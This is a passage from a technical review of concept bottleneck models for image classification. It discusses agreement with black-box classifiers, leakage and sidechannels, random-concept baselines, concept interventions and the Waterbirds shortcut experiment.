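Even a fair comparison of accuracy doesn't show whether the new model is still the same classifier. Schrodi and colleagues report 79.03% for their Unsupervised CBM on ImageNet and 80.9% for its black box. With these accuracies, the two models could disagree on anywhere from 1.87% to 40.07% of the images.

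Between 935 and about 20,000 predictions could change on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The lower figure requires that the concept model is right only when the black box is, and that both choose the same wrong class whenever both are wrong. The higher figure requires that the two models never misclassify the same image, so that the black box's errors (19.1% of images) and the concept model's (20.97%) add up.

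The concept model can change a prediction by turning a correct answer into an error, correcting an error, or replacing one error with another. If these changes affected 5%, 3.13% and 1.87% of all images respectively, the accuracy gap would still be 1.87 points, but 10% of predictions would have changed.

The range of possible disagreement between the two models narrows when both are very accurate. Given the published accuracies, MoIE with its residual must disagree with the black box on 4% to 28% of the bird images with ResNet-101, but on 5% to 7% of the animal images with the ViT.

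Inferring similar accuracy from high agreement is safer than the reverse. If two models return the same class for 99% of the images, their accuracies can't differ by more than one percentage point.

This limit doesn't apply to every measure of similarity. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) studied networks that predict numbers instead of classes and measured how much of their output a linear model could reproduce. Some linear models reproduced nearly all of the variation in a network's output but missed the part that made the network better than simpler methods. In several cases, they predicted the true values less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to the data. A close linear imitation can lose a network's whole advantage if the network's output is mostly linear and the advantage comes from small departures from linearity.

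Accuracy and agreement can also move in opposite directions. *Smoothing the Black-Box* (2026) examines copying a classifier by training the copy on signed distances, a measure of how far each example lies from the boundary between classes. In one setting, the classification errors of three kinds of neural-network copy fell by 7% to 17% on average, while their disagreement with the original rose by 4% to 8%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have preferred these copies, even though they resembled the original less. For copies made with gradient boosting, disagreement rose by 60% and the error barely changed. With the best settings, however, the neural networks improved on both measures on average.

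### What each model learns to reproduce

A concept model's training target affects how closely it is likely to follow the black box. MoIE's experts learn mainly from the black box's outputs, with a small weight on the true classes, although the later experts imitate a residual rather than the original network. Stammer and colleagues use the black box's outputs to select AnyBottle's concepts but train the final head on the true classes. AnyBottle is more accurate than its black box on three of six image datasets, so the two models must classify some images in those datasets differently.

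Most of the other methods train the final step only on the true labels. They include Unsupervised CBM, the post-hoc CBM and its hybrid, and the mixture of linear or symbolic experts by De Santis and colleagues. When these models share an encoder with a black box, they have no other connection to it. Training the final step on labels can correct some of the black box's errors, which is useful if the model is meant to replace the black box but not if it is meant to explain those errors.

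*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explicitly aims to preserve the original classifier. Its method, TextUnlock, keeps the classifier frozen and learns to match its class probabilities using text representations, without any true labels. The concept scores then come from comparing the converted image features with a list of phrases, and the weights from concepts to classes also come from text. Converting the classifier lowers accuracy by 0.2 points on average, and predicting from concepts lowers it further.

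Bağcı and colleagues need no such target for DUNE, which leaves the output unchanged.

### How to measure agreement

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, have two objections to how Zhang and colleagues measure agreement. One is that the measure ignores every class except the highest-scoring one. Suppose the black box gives a photograph a score of 5.0 for warbler and 4.9 for sparrow, and the concept model gives it 5.0 and 1.0. The two models agree on the warbler, but the concept model doesn't show that the black box scored the sparrow almost as high. Kumar and Ahuja therefore compare the scores for all classes.

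Kumar and Ahuja also object to how the prediction is computed from the concepts. Zhang and colleagues rebuild the embedding and pass it to the original head, as Yeh and colleagues do for their completeness score. A user who sees only a list of concepts with their importance couldn't follow that calculation, so high agreement may depend on a complicated step that isn't part of the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja instead use a plain weighted sum, with the importance values from the explanation as weights.

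This objection matters less for MoIE or Unsupervised CBM, whose own predictions one can compare directly with the black box's.

### Full agreement with meaningless concepts

Agreement also has a limit that no better measurement can remove. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove that random concepts can reproduce a black box's predictions exactly under certain assumptions. A small invented case shows why. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the black box's score for "gull" is a₁ − a₂. Someone picks two arbitrary directions and calls their scores "grey legs" and "solid belly":

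- grey legs = a₁ + 2a₂
- solid belly = 3a₁ − a₂

These equations can be solved for a₁ and a₂, so the concept scores still contain the whole embedding. For every image, −2/7 × grey legs + 3/7 × solid belly equals a₁ − a₂, so the concept model gives exactly the black box's score even though its concepts are unrelated to legs or bellies.

The general proof assumes that the embeddings lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions and that the black box's head is linear. If P is a matrix of random directions and U contains a set of axes for the subspace, the concept scores for an embedding a are

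c = σ(Pa),

where σ is a function that can be reversed, such as the hyperbolic tangent. A classifier can then recover the embedding as

a = U(PU)†σ⁻¹(c)

and apply the original head to it. The symbol † denotes a pseudoinverse, which plays the part of division for matrices. With random Gaussian directions, this works as soon as there are at least m concepts.

The number m can be much smaller than the embedding's length, so a moderately long concept list may be enough. But real embeddings are unlikely to lie in a perfectly flat subspace, and a head limited to a few concepts per image may be unable to do the reconstruction, so the proof doesn't imply that any particular published model works this way. It does mean that a perfect agreement rate would establish only that the concept model computes the same function, and the names of its concepts would need separate evidence.

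### Accuracy gaps and agreement by method

The table lists methods that start from a trained black box and have published results for both the black box and the concept model. The gap is the concept model's accuracy minus the black box's, in percentage points. Where nobody has reported agreement but both overall accuracies are known, the last column gives the range of agreement those accuracies allow.

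| Method and task | Reference black box | Images counted | Accuracy gap | Agreement with the black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoIE, experts only, birds | ResNet-101 | 90% | −2 as published; about −4.4 on the same images, if the black box equals the residual elsewhere | Not reported |
| MoIE with final residual, birds | ResNet-101 | All | −4 | Not reported; 72–96% possible |
| Hybrid post-hoc CBM, birds, as tested by Ghosh and colleagues | ResNet-101 | All | −3 | Not reported; 73–97% possible |
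| Unsupervised CBM, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | All | −1.87 | Not reported; 60–98% possible |
| AnyBottle, average of six datasets | Two-layer network on a frozen encoder | All, with equal weight for each class | −0.4 | Not reported |
| TopK SAE in place of the last layer's output, ImageNet | DINOv2 with a classifier | All | −2.1 | Not reported; 66–98% possible |
| DUNE, ImageNet | DINOv2 with a classifier | All | 0 | 100% by construction |

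## Whether the concepts carry the prediction

A concept model can agree with the black box on every image without basing its predictions on the properties its concepts name. Information about the class can also reach the prediction through leakage, when the concept scores contain more than the concepts' names imply, or through a sidechannel, which bypasses the scores. Methods that choose concepts separately for each image have another risk, because the choice itself can reveal the class.

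### Leakage and sidechannels

Suppose a model classifies gulls and sparrows that all have grey legs. It scores "grey legs" at 0.9 for every gull and 0.8 for every sparrow. Both scores mean that the legs are grey, but a class predictor can separate the birds perfectly by checking whether the score is above 0.85. The explanation is "grey legs" for both species, although leg colour can't distinguish them. This is leakage, and rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would remove it.

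*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two kinds of leakage in terms of mutual information. Let Cᵢ be the true label of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of that concept, and Y the class.

- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y). The representation contains more information about the class than the true label does. If half of the birds above are gulls, the label "grey legs" provides 0 bits about the species and the score provides 1.
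- Interconcept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). The representation contains extra information about another concept, for example if the score for "grey legs" also reveals a hooked bill.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) introduced a measure for each kind of leakage and found both kinds in concept embedding models. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), these models may be even less interpretable than ordinary CBMs, because the vector for each concept can hold more unrelated information than a single score.

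Debot and Marra illustrate a sidechannel with a linear layer whose inputs are the concepts and one unnamed number. If that number encodes the class, the layer can ignore the concepts. Its weights are easy to read, but they show only that the prediction depends on the unnamed number.

### Random concepts and the number of effective concepts

As the proof by Schmalwasser and colleagues shows, leakage can be so extensive that the concepts don't need to mean anything. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, drew k concept directions at random and asked how closely a linear head on the resulting scores could imitate a linear classifier on the full embedding. Let d be the length of the embedding, w the original classifier's weights for one class, and λₘₐₓ the largest variance of the embeddings along any direction. They prove that the expected squared error of the best imitation is at most

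λₘₐₓ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d.

A ResNet-18 embedding has 512 numbers, so 256 random concepts halve this limit and 512 reproduce the classifier's scores exactly.

To imitate the classifier with random concepts, the head generally needs many of them for each class. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

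NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0].

Here C is the number of classes, Wᵢⱼ is the weight of concept j for class i, and the bracket is 1 if the weight isn't zero and 0 otherwise. A head with 1,000 non-zero weights for 200 species has an NEC of 5.

Srivastava and colleagues also built a model, VLG-CBM, to reduce the mismatch between concepts and images. A language model generates concepts for each class, and an object detector searches the training images for them. They drop any concept that the detector never finds, which removes many invisible ones such as "loud music". The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5.

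| Dataset and encoder | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49% | 60.30% | 73.15% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

On CIFAR-10, random concepts come close to the best possible accuracy when the head can use enough of them, but they fall 21 points behind VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5. Limiting the number of concepts therefore helps separate meaningful concepts from meaningless ones.

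The last row is an exception. With a ResNet-18 already trained on the bird species, random concepts beat Label-free CBM by 15 points and come within seven points of VLG-CBM. The embedding probably separates the species so well that many directions are useful. The head can also choose any five of 512 random directions for each species, which allows about 288 billion combinations. An NEC of 5 therefore doesn't guarantee that the concepts are meaningful. A model's lead over random concepts at the same NEC is more informative than its accuracy. For VLG-CBM on the birds, this lead is 35 points with CLIP but only seven with the ResNet-18.

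Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether a model's top concepts determine its predictions. On CUB, they deleted all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of the predictions of Label-free CBM, and 81% and 98% for LaBo and LM4CV, two other models that take their concepts from a language model. An explanation that lists only the top five concepts of these models therefore leaves out much of what decides the class. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, but it had about five weights per class to begin with, so there was almost nothing to delete.

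### How a choice of concepts can give away the class

The NEC counts weights, so it doesn't measure information that enters through a gate. Suppose a model has to tell cats from dogs using two concepts, "grass" and "sky", that have nothing to do with the animal. A gate takes the whole image as input and keeps one concept. In training, it learns to keep "grass" for cats and "sky" for dogs. The model then uses the value of "grass" after the gate as the score for "cat", and the value of "sky" as the score for "dog".

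| Photograph | Grass | Sky | Grass after the gate | Sky after the gate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | Cat |
| Dog 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Dog |
| Dog 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Dog |

Cat 1 and dog 1 have the same concept scores, so the scores alone can't distinguish them. The model still classifies every photograph correctly because the gate has already identified the animal, but the explanation for both cats is "grass".

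This model is excellent by most of the usual measures. Its accuracy and coverage are 100%, it uses one concept per image, and its NEC is 1. Setting the chosen concept to zero reduces its accuracy to chance, so the test that Ghosh and colleagues used for MoIE would suggest that the prediction depends on grass. A better test is to vary the "grass" score without setting it to zero. The model labels Cat 1 a cat whether the score is 0.1 or 0.9, so the prediction depends only on which concept the gate chooses.

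A gate can do this with just eight switches. They have 256 possible settings, enough to give each of the 200 bird species in CUB a different one.

The Bernoulli switches of Panousis and colleagues could pass on the class in this way. Their results with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, whose embedding has 1,024 numbers, are suggestive:

| Dataset | Concepts in the vocabulary | Accuracy without switches | Accuracy with switches | Change (points) |
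|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 81.90% | 86.50% | +4.60 |
| CUB | 211 | 64.70% | 72.26% | +7.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 63.40% | 67.60% | +4.20 |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 52.90% | 52.70% | −0.20 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 71.20% | 72.20% | +1.00 |

The switches help most where the vocabulary is smaller than the embedding, so the concept scores can't hold all of the embedding's information. This is consistent with the switches supplying some of the missing information, but doesn't prove it, because the pattern is less clear with CLIP's larger encoder and because switching off noisy scores can also improve accuracy. A direct test would replace every active score with 1 and measure how well the model classifies images from the switches alone.

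### Evidence from explanations made of pixels

Researchers first studied this problem in methods that explain a prediction by selecting a few pixels. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined methods that train a selector together with a predictor that sees only the selected pixels. One of them, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel, because the selector classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the result in the position of the pixel it selected.

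They prove that this is the best solution for such methods when the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises larger selections. The optimal selector then picks at most one feature per image. All five vocabularies in the table above have more concepts than the dataset has classes. However, the proof allows any predictor, whereas Panousis and colleagues use a linear one, and their gates keep more than one concept on average. The proof therefore shows that training can reward encoding the class, but it doesn't establish that these gates do so.

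To detect the problem, Jethani and colleagues train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of appearing. Because the pixels are chosen at random, the choice carries no information about the digit, and the evaluator has to learn from the pixels' values. They then give EVAL-X the pixels that a method selected.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
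|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. REAL-X, the paper's own method, trains its predictor on random selections from the start. Two radiologists also ranked the explanations of four methods for 50 chest x-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X had 3.57. The same approach should work for concepts. One could train a class predictor on random subsets of the concept scores, then test it on the subsets that a gate selects.

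*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives a general definition, under which an explanation encodes the class if knowing which features the method selected adds information about the class beyond the features' values. In the cat and dog example, a "grass" score of 0.7 leaves the probability of a cat at 50%, but learning that the gate selected "grass" raises it to 100%.

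Encoding can also happen when the selected features are relevant. Puli and colleagues describe three fair coin flips, a, b and c, each either 0 or 1. If c is 1, the class equals a 90% of the time, and if c is 0, it equals b 90% of the time. An explanation could show a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never show c, although c affects every case. Someone who knows this rule can predict the class with 90% accuracy, but someone who sees only the value of a, without knowing why it was chosen, is right 70% of the time.

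EVAL-X doesn't reliably detect this. It scores the explanation that hides c higher than one that always shows c, because c alone doesn't help predict the class. Puli and colleagues propose a score called STRIPE-X and prove that it ranks every explanation without encoding above every explanation with it.

Jethani and colleagues give a medical example of a feature like c. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest x-ray is more useful for predicting death. An explanation that shows only the scan leaves out the troponin result, which is the reason for relying on the scan.

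### What each selector takes as input

A selector that uses the image can add information about the class beyond the concept scores, so two images with the same scores may get different classes. This can't happen if the selector uses only the scores, because the whole prediction is then a function of them.

| Method | Input to the selection | Can the selection add information that the concept scores lack? |
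|---|---|---|
| MoIE | Concept scores | No, although its final residual uses the embedding |
| Unsupervised CBM | Concept scores | No |
| AnyBottle | Concept scores and the class probabilities computed from them | No |
| Variational Information Pursuit | Earlier answers | No |
| Bernoulli switches of Panousis and colleagues | Image embedding | Yes |
| Concept-based Memory Reasoner | Image embedding | Yes |
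| Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts | Image embedding | Yes |

The effect can be large. In De Santis and colleagues' mixture, the selector recovered nearly all the accuracy lost by using only nine animal concepts.

An explanation can be incomplete even where the table has a "no". A selector in MoIE could send a bird to an expert because of its hooked bill, and the expert's rule might include only grey legs. The bill, like the troponin test, would affect the prediction without appearing in the explanation. The concept scores can also leak information, which a selector can use if it receives them unrounded.

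### Switching the sidechannel off

Debot and Marra describe many kinds of concept model with one formula. If x is the image, c the concepts, z the sidechannel and y the class, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z),

where the sum runs over all values of c and z. In a model with a residual, z may be a vector or a number. In the Memory Reasoner, it is the choice of rule. The formula therefore treats a selector that looks at the image as a sidechannel, even if every rule it can choose is readable.

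To switch the sidechannel off, they replace p(z | x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image, such as the average over the training images. The image can then affect the prediction only through the concepts. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same after this replacement. For the cats and dogs, the average gate keeps each concept half the time. If the model averages the resulting predictions, both classes are equally likely for every photograph. Whichever class it picks to break the tie, the new prediction matches the original for half the photographs, so the SIS is 50%.

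This also shows that the SIS needs a baseline, because a high score means little when one class dominates. A model that ignores its concepts still scores 50% here, and if it predicts "young" for 80% of faces, it can score 80% by always answering "young" once the sidechannel is off.

The score can also serve as a training target. Debot and Marra add a penalty for the difference between the class probabilities with and without the sidechannel, and a weight β determines how much accuracy the model gives up for independence. They tested this on two tasks:

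- CelebA, where the models predict whether a face is male, young or attractive from the other attributes, which don't fully determine the answer.
- MNIST-Addition, where the models add two handwritten digits. The concepts are the digits, so they do determine the answer.

Models trained only for accuracy had low independence scores, even on MNIST-Addition, where a model with a flexible class predictor doesn't need a sidechannel. With the penalty, such models became both accurate and independent on that task. On CelebA, higher independence reduced accuracy, but the loss could be small. The most accurate linear model reached 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Without the penalty, many of its largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed numbers in the sidechannel, whereas with the penalty they belonged to concepts such as grey hair.

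Linear models on MNIST-Addition were either accurate or independent, but not both. Debot and Marra conclude that a simple class predictor may need a sidechannel even when the concepts are sufficient, but this result depends partly on how they set up the output. For digits i and j and a possible sum s, the score 2s(i + j) − s² is linear in the concepts and highest for the correct sum. For 3 and 4, it is 48 for a sum of 6, 49 for 7 and 48 for 8. A linear layer that picks the highest score can therefore solve the task. Their linear models instead make a separate yes-or-no decision for each sum, which no linear formula can get right for every pair of digits. The Memory Reasoner also did badly on this task until they gave it rules from a decision tree, which brought it close to perfect on both accuracy and independence.

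### How precise and how complete is the score?

Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how far an SIS measured on n test images may be from the true value. The probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). They state that a score of 60% on 1,000 images has a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but this doesn't follow from the formula. Setting the probability to 0.05 gives

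ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043,

so the interval is 55.7% to 64.3%. For a margin of two points, the formula requires about 4,600 images. The mistake doesn't affect their experiments, but anyone who uses the SIS to approve a model should calculate the wider interval.

They also compare the SIS with a completeness score that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022, which is different from that of Yeh and colleagues. It divides the information that the concepts contain about the class by the information in the concepts and the image together:

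τ = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

Debot and Marra object that τ can be high when the explanation is useless. If the concepts determine the class, a sidechannel can hold the same information in an unreadable form. A linear layer could then put all its weight on the sidechannel and none on the concepts, and τ would still be 1. This objection is fair if the purpose is to find out what the model uses, but τ is useful for finding out whether the concepts could support the prediction. For the cats and dogs it would be 0, because grass and sky contain no information about the animal.

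The SIS doesn't measure leakage. A plain CBM has no sidechannel, so its SIS is 100% even if its concepts are random directions. Debot and Marra avoid this problem in their experiments by rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 and by not training the concept predictor on the class error. A model with unrounded scores needs a separate check for leakage, even if its SIS is high.

### Is some leakage desirable?

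Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers shouldn't try to remove all leakage. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model needs extra information to reach the accuracy people expect, but users must still be able to correct the concepts and see the effect.

Such "benign leakage" has two conditions. The representation must divide into parts that hold the concepts and a remainder R that holds whatever else the class depends on. Changing a concept must also affect only that concept's part. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the class error after replacing all predicted concepts with their true labels. If C stands for the true labels, the lowest possible error is the entropy

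H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, so reducing the error means putting more of the missing information into R.

The main test uses the CUB birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model is an independent CBM with almost no leakage, and the other is a hybrid with 500 additional unnamed numbers.

- The hybrid was much more accurate, at 73.31% compared with 47.61%.
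- It predicted the concepts about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.937 compared with 0.939.
- On average, 4.31 of the five most important inputs for a species were the same in both models. Two training runs of the independent CBM shared 4.45, and a hybrid without the extra training term shared only 2.01 with it.

Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone should call the independent model interpretable but not the hybrid. One answer is that the top five inputs may not determine the class. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the top five concepts in three other models, at least 49% of the predictions changed. Repeating their test on the hybrid would show how much its 500 unnamed numbers matter.

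The accuracies suggest that the hybrid's sidechannel matters a great deal. On at least 25.7% of all images, the hybrid must be right and the independent model wrong. If switching off the sidechannel lowered the hybrid's accuracy to the independent model's, its SIS could be at most 74.3%.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that, with an incomplete list of concepts, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But the independent model's concepts determine its predictions, including its errors, even though they can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species. The hybrid is the better choice for someone who mainly wants accurate predictions and a way to correct some of the concepts, but its accuracy isn't evidence that those 22 concepts can replace a black box. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that leakage may help a model exploit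 misleading correlations, and treats this as a general problem of neural networks.

### Training against leakage

Others try to reduce leakage without losing accuracy. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, add a term to the training of existing CBMs that penalises information about the image in the concepts but rewards information about the class. If X is the image, Z the internal representation, C the concepts and Y the class, training maximises

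I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C).

The table shows some of Galliamov and colleagues' results on the CUB birds. IntCEM is a concept embedding model whose training includes corrections to its concepts. The leakage score measures how much unrelated information individual concepts contain, and lower is better. The last column shows results after they removed the half of the concepts most useful for predicting the species.

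| Model | Accuracy | Leakage, all concepts | Leakage, half of the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 70.8% | 4.69 | 16.29 |
| Joint CBM with the new term | 72.7% | 2.01 | 13.26 |
| IntCEM | 75.9% | 8.74 | 20.85 |
| IntCEM with the new term | 77.8% | 6.15 | 17.22 |

Leakage fell and accuracy rose slightly, so removing leakage doesn't have to make a CBM less accurate. But the black box for these birds reaches 91.9%, and the paper's best model is 14 points lower. The gap is much smaller on the other two datasets. For the animals, the best model reaches 88.6% and the black box 89.3%. On aPY, a collection of everyday objects, the best model reaches 87.9%, slightly above the black box's 86.6%.

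It isn't clear why the method works. Galliamov and colleagues expected the new term to reduce how much information about the image the concepts contain, and it did for IntCEM. But the ordinary CBMs without the term retained less of this information than those with it, and still leaked more. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the versions without the term discard useful details along with the noise. Tests of six values of β were also inconclusive.

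The last column partly supports Espinosa Zarlenga's argument, because every model in the table leaked far more when important concepts were missing. The new term also helped less in that case. It reduced the joint CBM's leakage by 57% with the full concept list, but by only 19% with half of it.

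## Whether people can use the concepts to find and correct errors

A doctor who sees that a model has wrongly scored a blue-whitish veil as present can lower the score, but this helps only if the prediction depends on what the score means. Researchers usually test such corrections using a dataset's labels instead of people. The few experiments with people give much weaker results.

### Replacing a wrong concept score

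In a test-time intervention, someone changes a concept score in a trained model, and the model recalculates the class. Suppose a model's score for the Savannah sparrow is 3 × "striped chest" and its score for Le Conte's sparrow is 2 × "warm-coloured chest". If the two concepts score 0.1 and 0.6 for a photograph, the class scores are 0.3 and 1.2, so the model predicts Le Conte's sparrow. If a user sees stripes and sets "striped chest" to 1, the Savannah sparrow's score rises to 3, and the model predicts that species instead.

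*Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes another intervention, in which the user edits the image itself, for example by enhancing faint dots on the skin until the model detects them. The benefit of both interventions depends on which images and concepts people check.

Ghosh and colleagues use MoIE to choose both. They pick the concepts with the highest attention scores and replace their predicted values with the dataset's labels. For efficiency, they also tried this on only the images that reach the last two experts, since those images tend to be the hardest. With the ViT as the black box, replacing 20 concepts raised accuracy on the birds from 91% to 96%. The 91% equals the experts' accuracy on all the images they cover, so both figures may be averages over all of those images.

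MoIE also beat the single-model baselines when Ghosh and colleagues intervened on all images. They didn't run the hard-image test on the baselines because those models can't directly identify hard images. However, a single model's own confidence could probably be used to pick them out.

### Why labels are better than human corrections

Ghosh and colleagues assume the labels are always correct, so the rise to 96% shows what perfect corrections could achieve. Because the labels on CUB describe the species and not the photograph, they may even allow corrections that a person looking at the photograph couldn't make. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that a bird photographed from behind may still have the label "striped breast".

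Such labels also reveal part of the answer. With all 108, a lookup table could identify any species whose list of labels is unique, without using the image. Twenty labels reveal less, but some of the five-point gain may still come from information about the species that isn't visible in the photograph.

Newer papers also simulate the user. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) classifies images from captions and adds the top concept of the correct class to each caption. This raised accuracy from 60.6% to 72.8% on the 20 kinds of flower misclassified most often. Choosing the concept requires knowing the correct class, though the paper calls this human intervention. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the simulated user lowers the score of an influential concept that the labels mark as absent.

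*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises the scores of concepts that the labels mark as present, then repeats the test as a control with the labels assigned to the wrong concepts. The benefit depended on the correct assignment, so raising the same number of arbitrary scores isn't enough. But the wrong assignment destroys both a concept's visible meaning and what its label reveals about the class, so the control can't show which of the two matters.

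### Finding and repairing the Waterbirds shortcut

Ghosh and colleagues also used MoIE to look for a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but not in general. In the Waterbirds dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers placed CUB's landbirds in front of forests and bamboo and its waterbirds in front of oceans and lakes. A ResNet-50 learned to rely on the background, correctly classifying 96% of waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land.

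The experiment had three steps:

1. **Detection.** They extracted a MoIE from the biased black box. For a waterbird that the black box had mistaken for a landbird, the rule included "forest".
2. **Repair.** They inserted metadata normalisation layers between the network's convolutional layers and fine-tuned it. For each batch of images, such a layer uses regression to estimate how the background affects the network's features, then removes that effect.
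3. **Verification.** They retrained the concept predictor on the repaired network and extracted a new MoIE. Its rules contained no background concepts, and its accuracy was between 89% and 91% for waterbirds on either background.

The gap between the two backgrounds shrank from 29 points to about two. The first pair of figures comes from the biased black box and the second from a MoIE extracted from the repaired one, so they don't show how much each step contributed.

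### How much the explanation contributed

*Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, allows a better comparison. It reports average accuracy and accuracy for the worst group, where a group is one kind of bird on one kind of background. GroupDRO is an existing training method that concentrates on the groups with the largest errors.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
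|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| GroupDRO | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| Black box with metadata normalisation | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| MoIE from the repaired black box, experts only (coverage) | 91.0% (91%) | 93.7% (87%) |
| The same MoIE with its final residual | 90.2% | 92.1% |

Metadata normalisation accounts for the whole improvement. The repaired black box is better than the MoIE extracted from it on both measures, although Ghosh and colleagues present the table as evidence that MoIE eliminates shortcuts. In the last row, the average accuracy over all images is lower than the accuracy for the worst group. This is impossible, so one of the two figures must be wrong or use a different definition.

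The explanation helped by identifying the background as the problem. This is useful when nobody suspects a shortcut, but here the researchers had created the shortcut themselves and had included background concepts in the vocabulary. A MoIE restricted to CUB's bird attributes couldn't have produced a rule containing "forest". The repair also requires information about each training image's background, and anyone who has that can find the problem by comparing accuracy on land and water backgrounds.

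It is also unclear whether finding the shortcut required instance-specific concepts. Most landbirds in such a dataset appear on land, so a single rule for the whole class might well include "forest". A MoIE baseline with a single logic network could have settled this, but the Waterbirds results don't include one.

The absence of "forest" from the new rules is weaker evidence of a successful repair than it looks. After the repair, the concept predictor's accuracy on all the background concepts fell well below MoIE's 70% cut-off, so "forest" couldn't have appeared in the rules whatever the black box was using. That low accuracy is better evidence that the repair worked, as is the similar accuracy on both backgrounds.

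### When a short list makes a shortcut easier to see

A concept model that imitates a black box also imitates its shortcuts, as Stammer and colleagues acknowledge for AnyBottle. If the black box recognises landbirds by the forest, a faithful explanation should include the forest, and the concept model will make the same mistakes. They expect AnyBottle's small number of concepts to make such shortcuts easier to find, but they didn't test this with people.

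Their argument is reasonable, since someone can check the names of a few dozen concepts but not of several thousand. Still, a short list only helps under certain conditions:

- The vocabulary must contain the shortcut, and its name must be right. A reader won't notice a forest that appears in the list as "green plumage".
- The reader must know that the concept shouldn't matter. "Forest" may look like a sensible reason to call something a landbird.
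- The list must include the shortcut for the image in question. When MoIE shortens a rule, "forest" drops out if a higher-ranked concept such as the bill is enough to preserve the prediction, even though the forest influenced the expert's score.

The last condition is a reason to look at individual explanations, especially for misclassified images. When a waterbird stands in a forest, the bird and the background suggest different classes, so the shortcut is more likely to appear in the rule.

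How short the list has to be is less clear. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) asked people to recognise concepts and guess a model's prediction from explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that those participants preferred to see no more than 32. MoIE's longest rules have far more than that. But a preference for shorter lists doesn't prove that people find more shortcuts with them.

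People can sometimes correct a model's reliance on a shortcut by deleting concepts. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with models whose training data contained correlations that no longer held in the test data. Deleting the concepts that participants chose worked better than deleting concepts at random, and nearly as well as fine-tuning the model. This result is more encouraging than the evidence on correcting individual images.

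### Doctors and blackjack players

Furby and colleagues had people make the corrections themselves. In one experiment, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. They could see a CBM's prediction and its 22 concepts, and change any concept score with a slider. The model was right on 70% of these images.

Seven participants made 93 changes in total, but only 14 changed the model's prediction. Those who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of their images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. The corrections often made the concepts more accurate, but the model's predictions mostly didn't improve. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weights the concepts differently from how people would.

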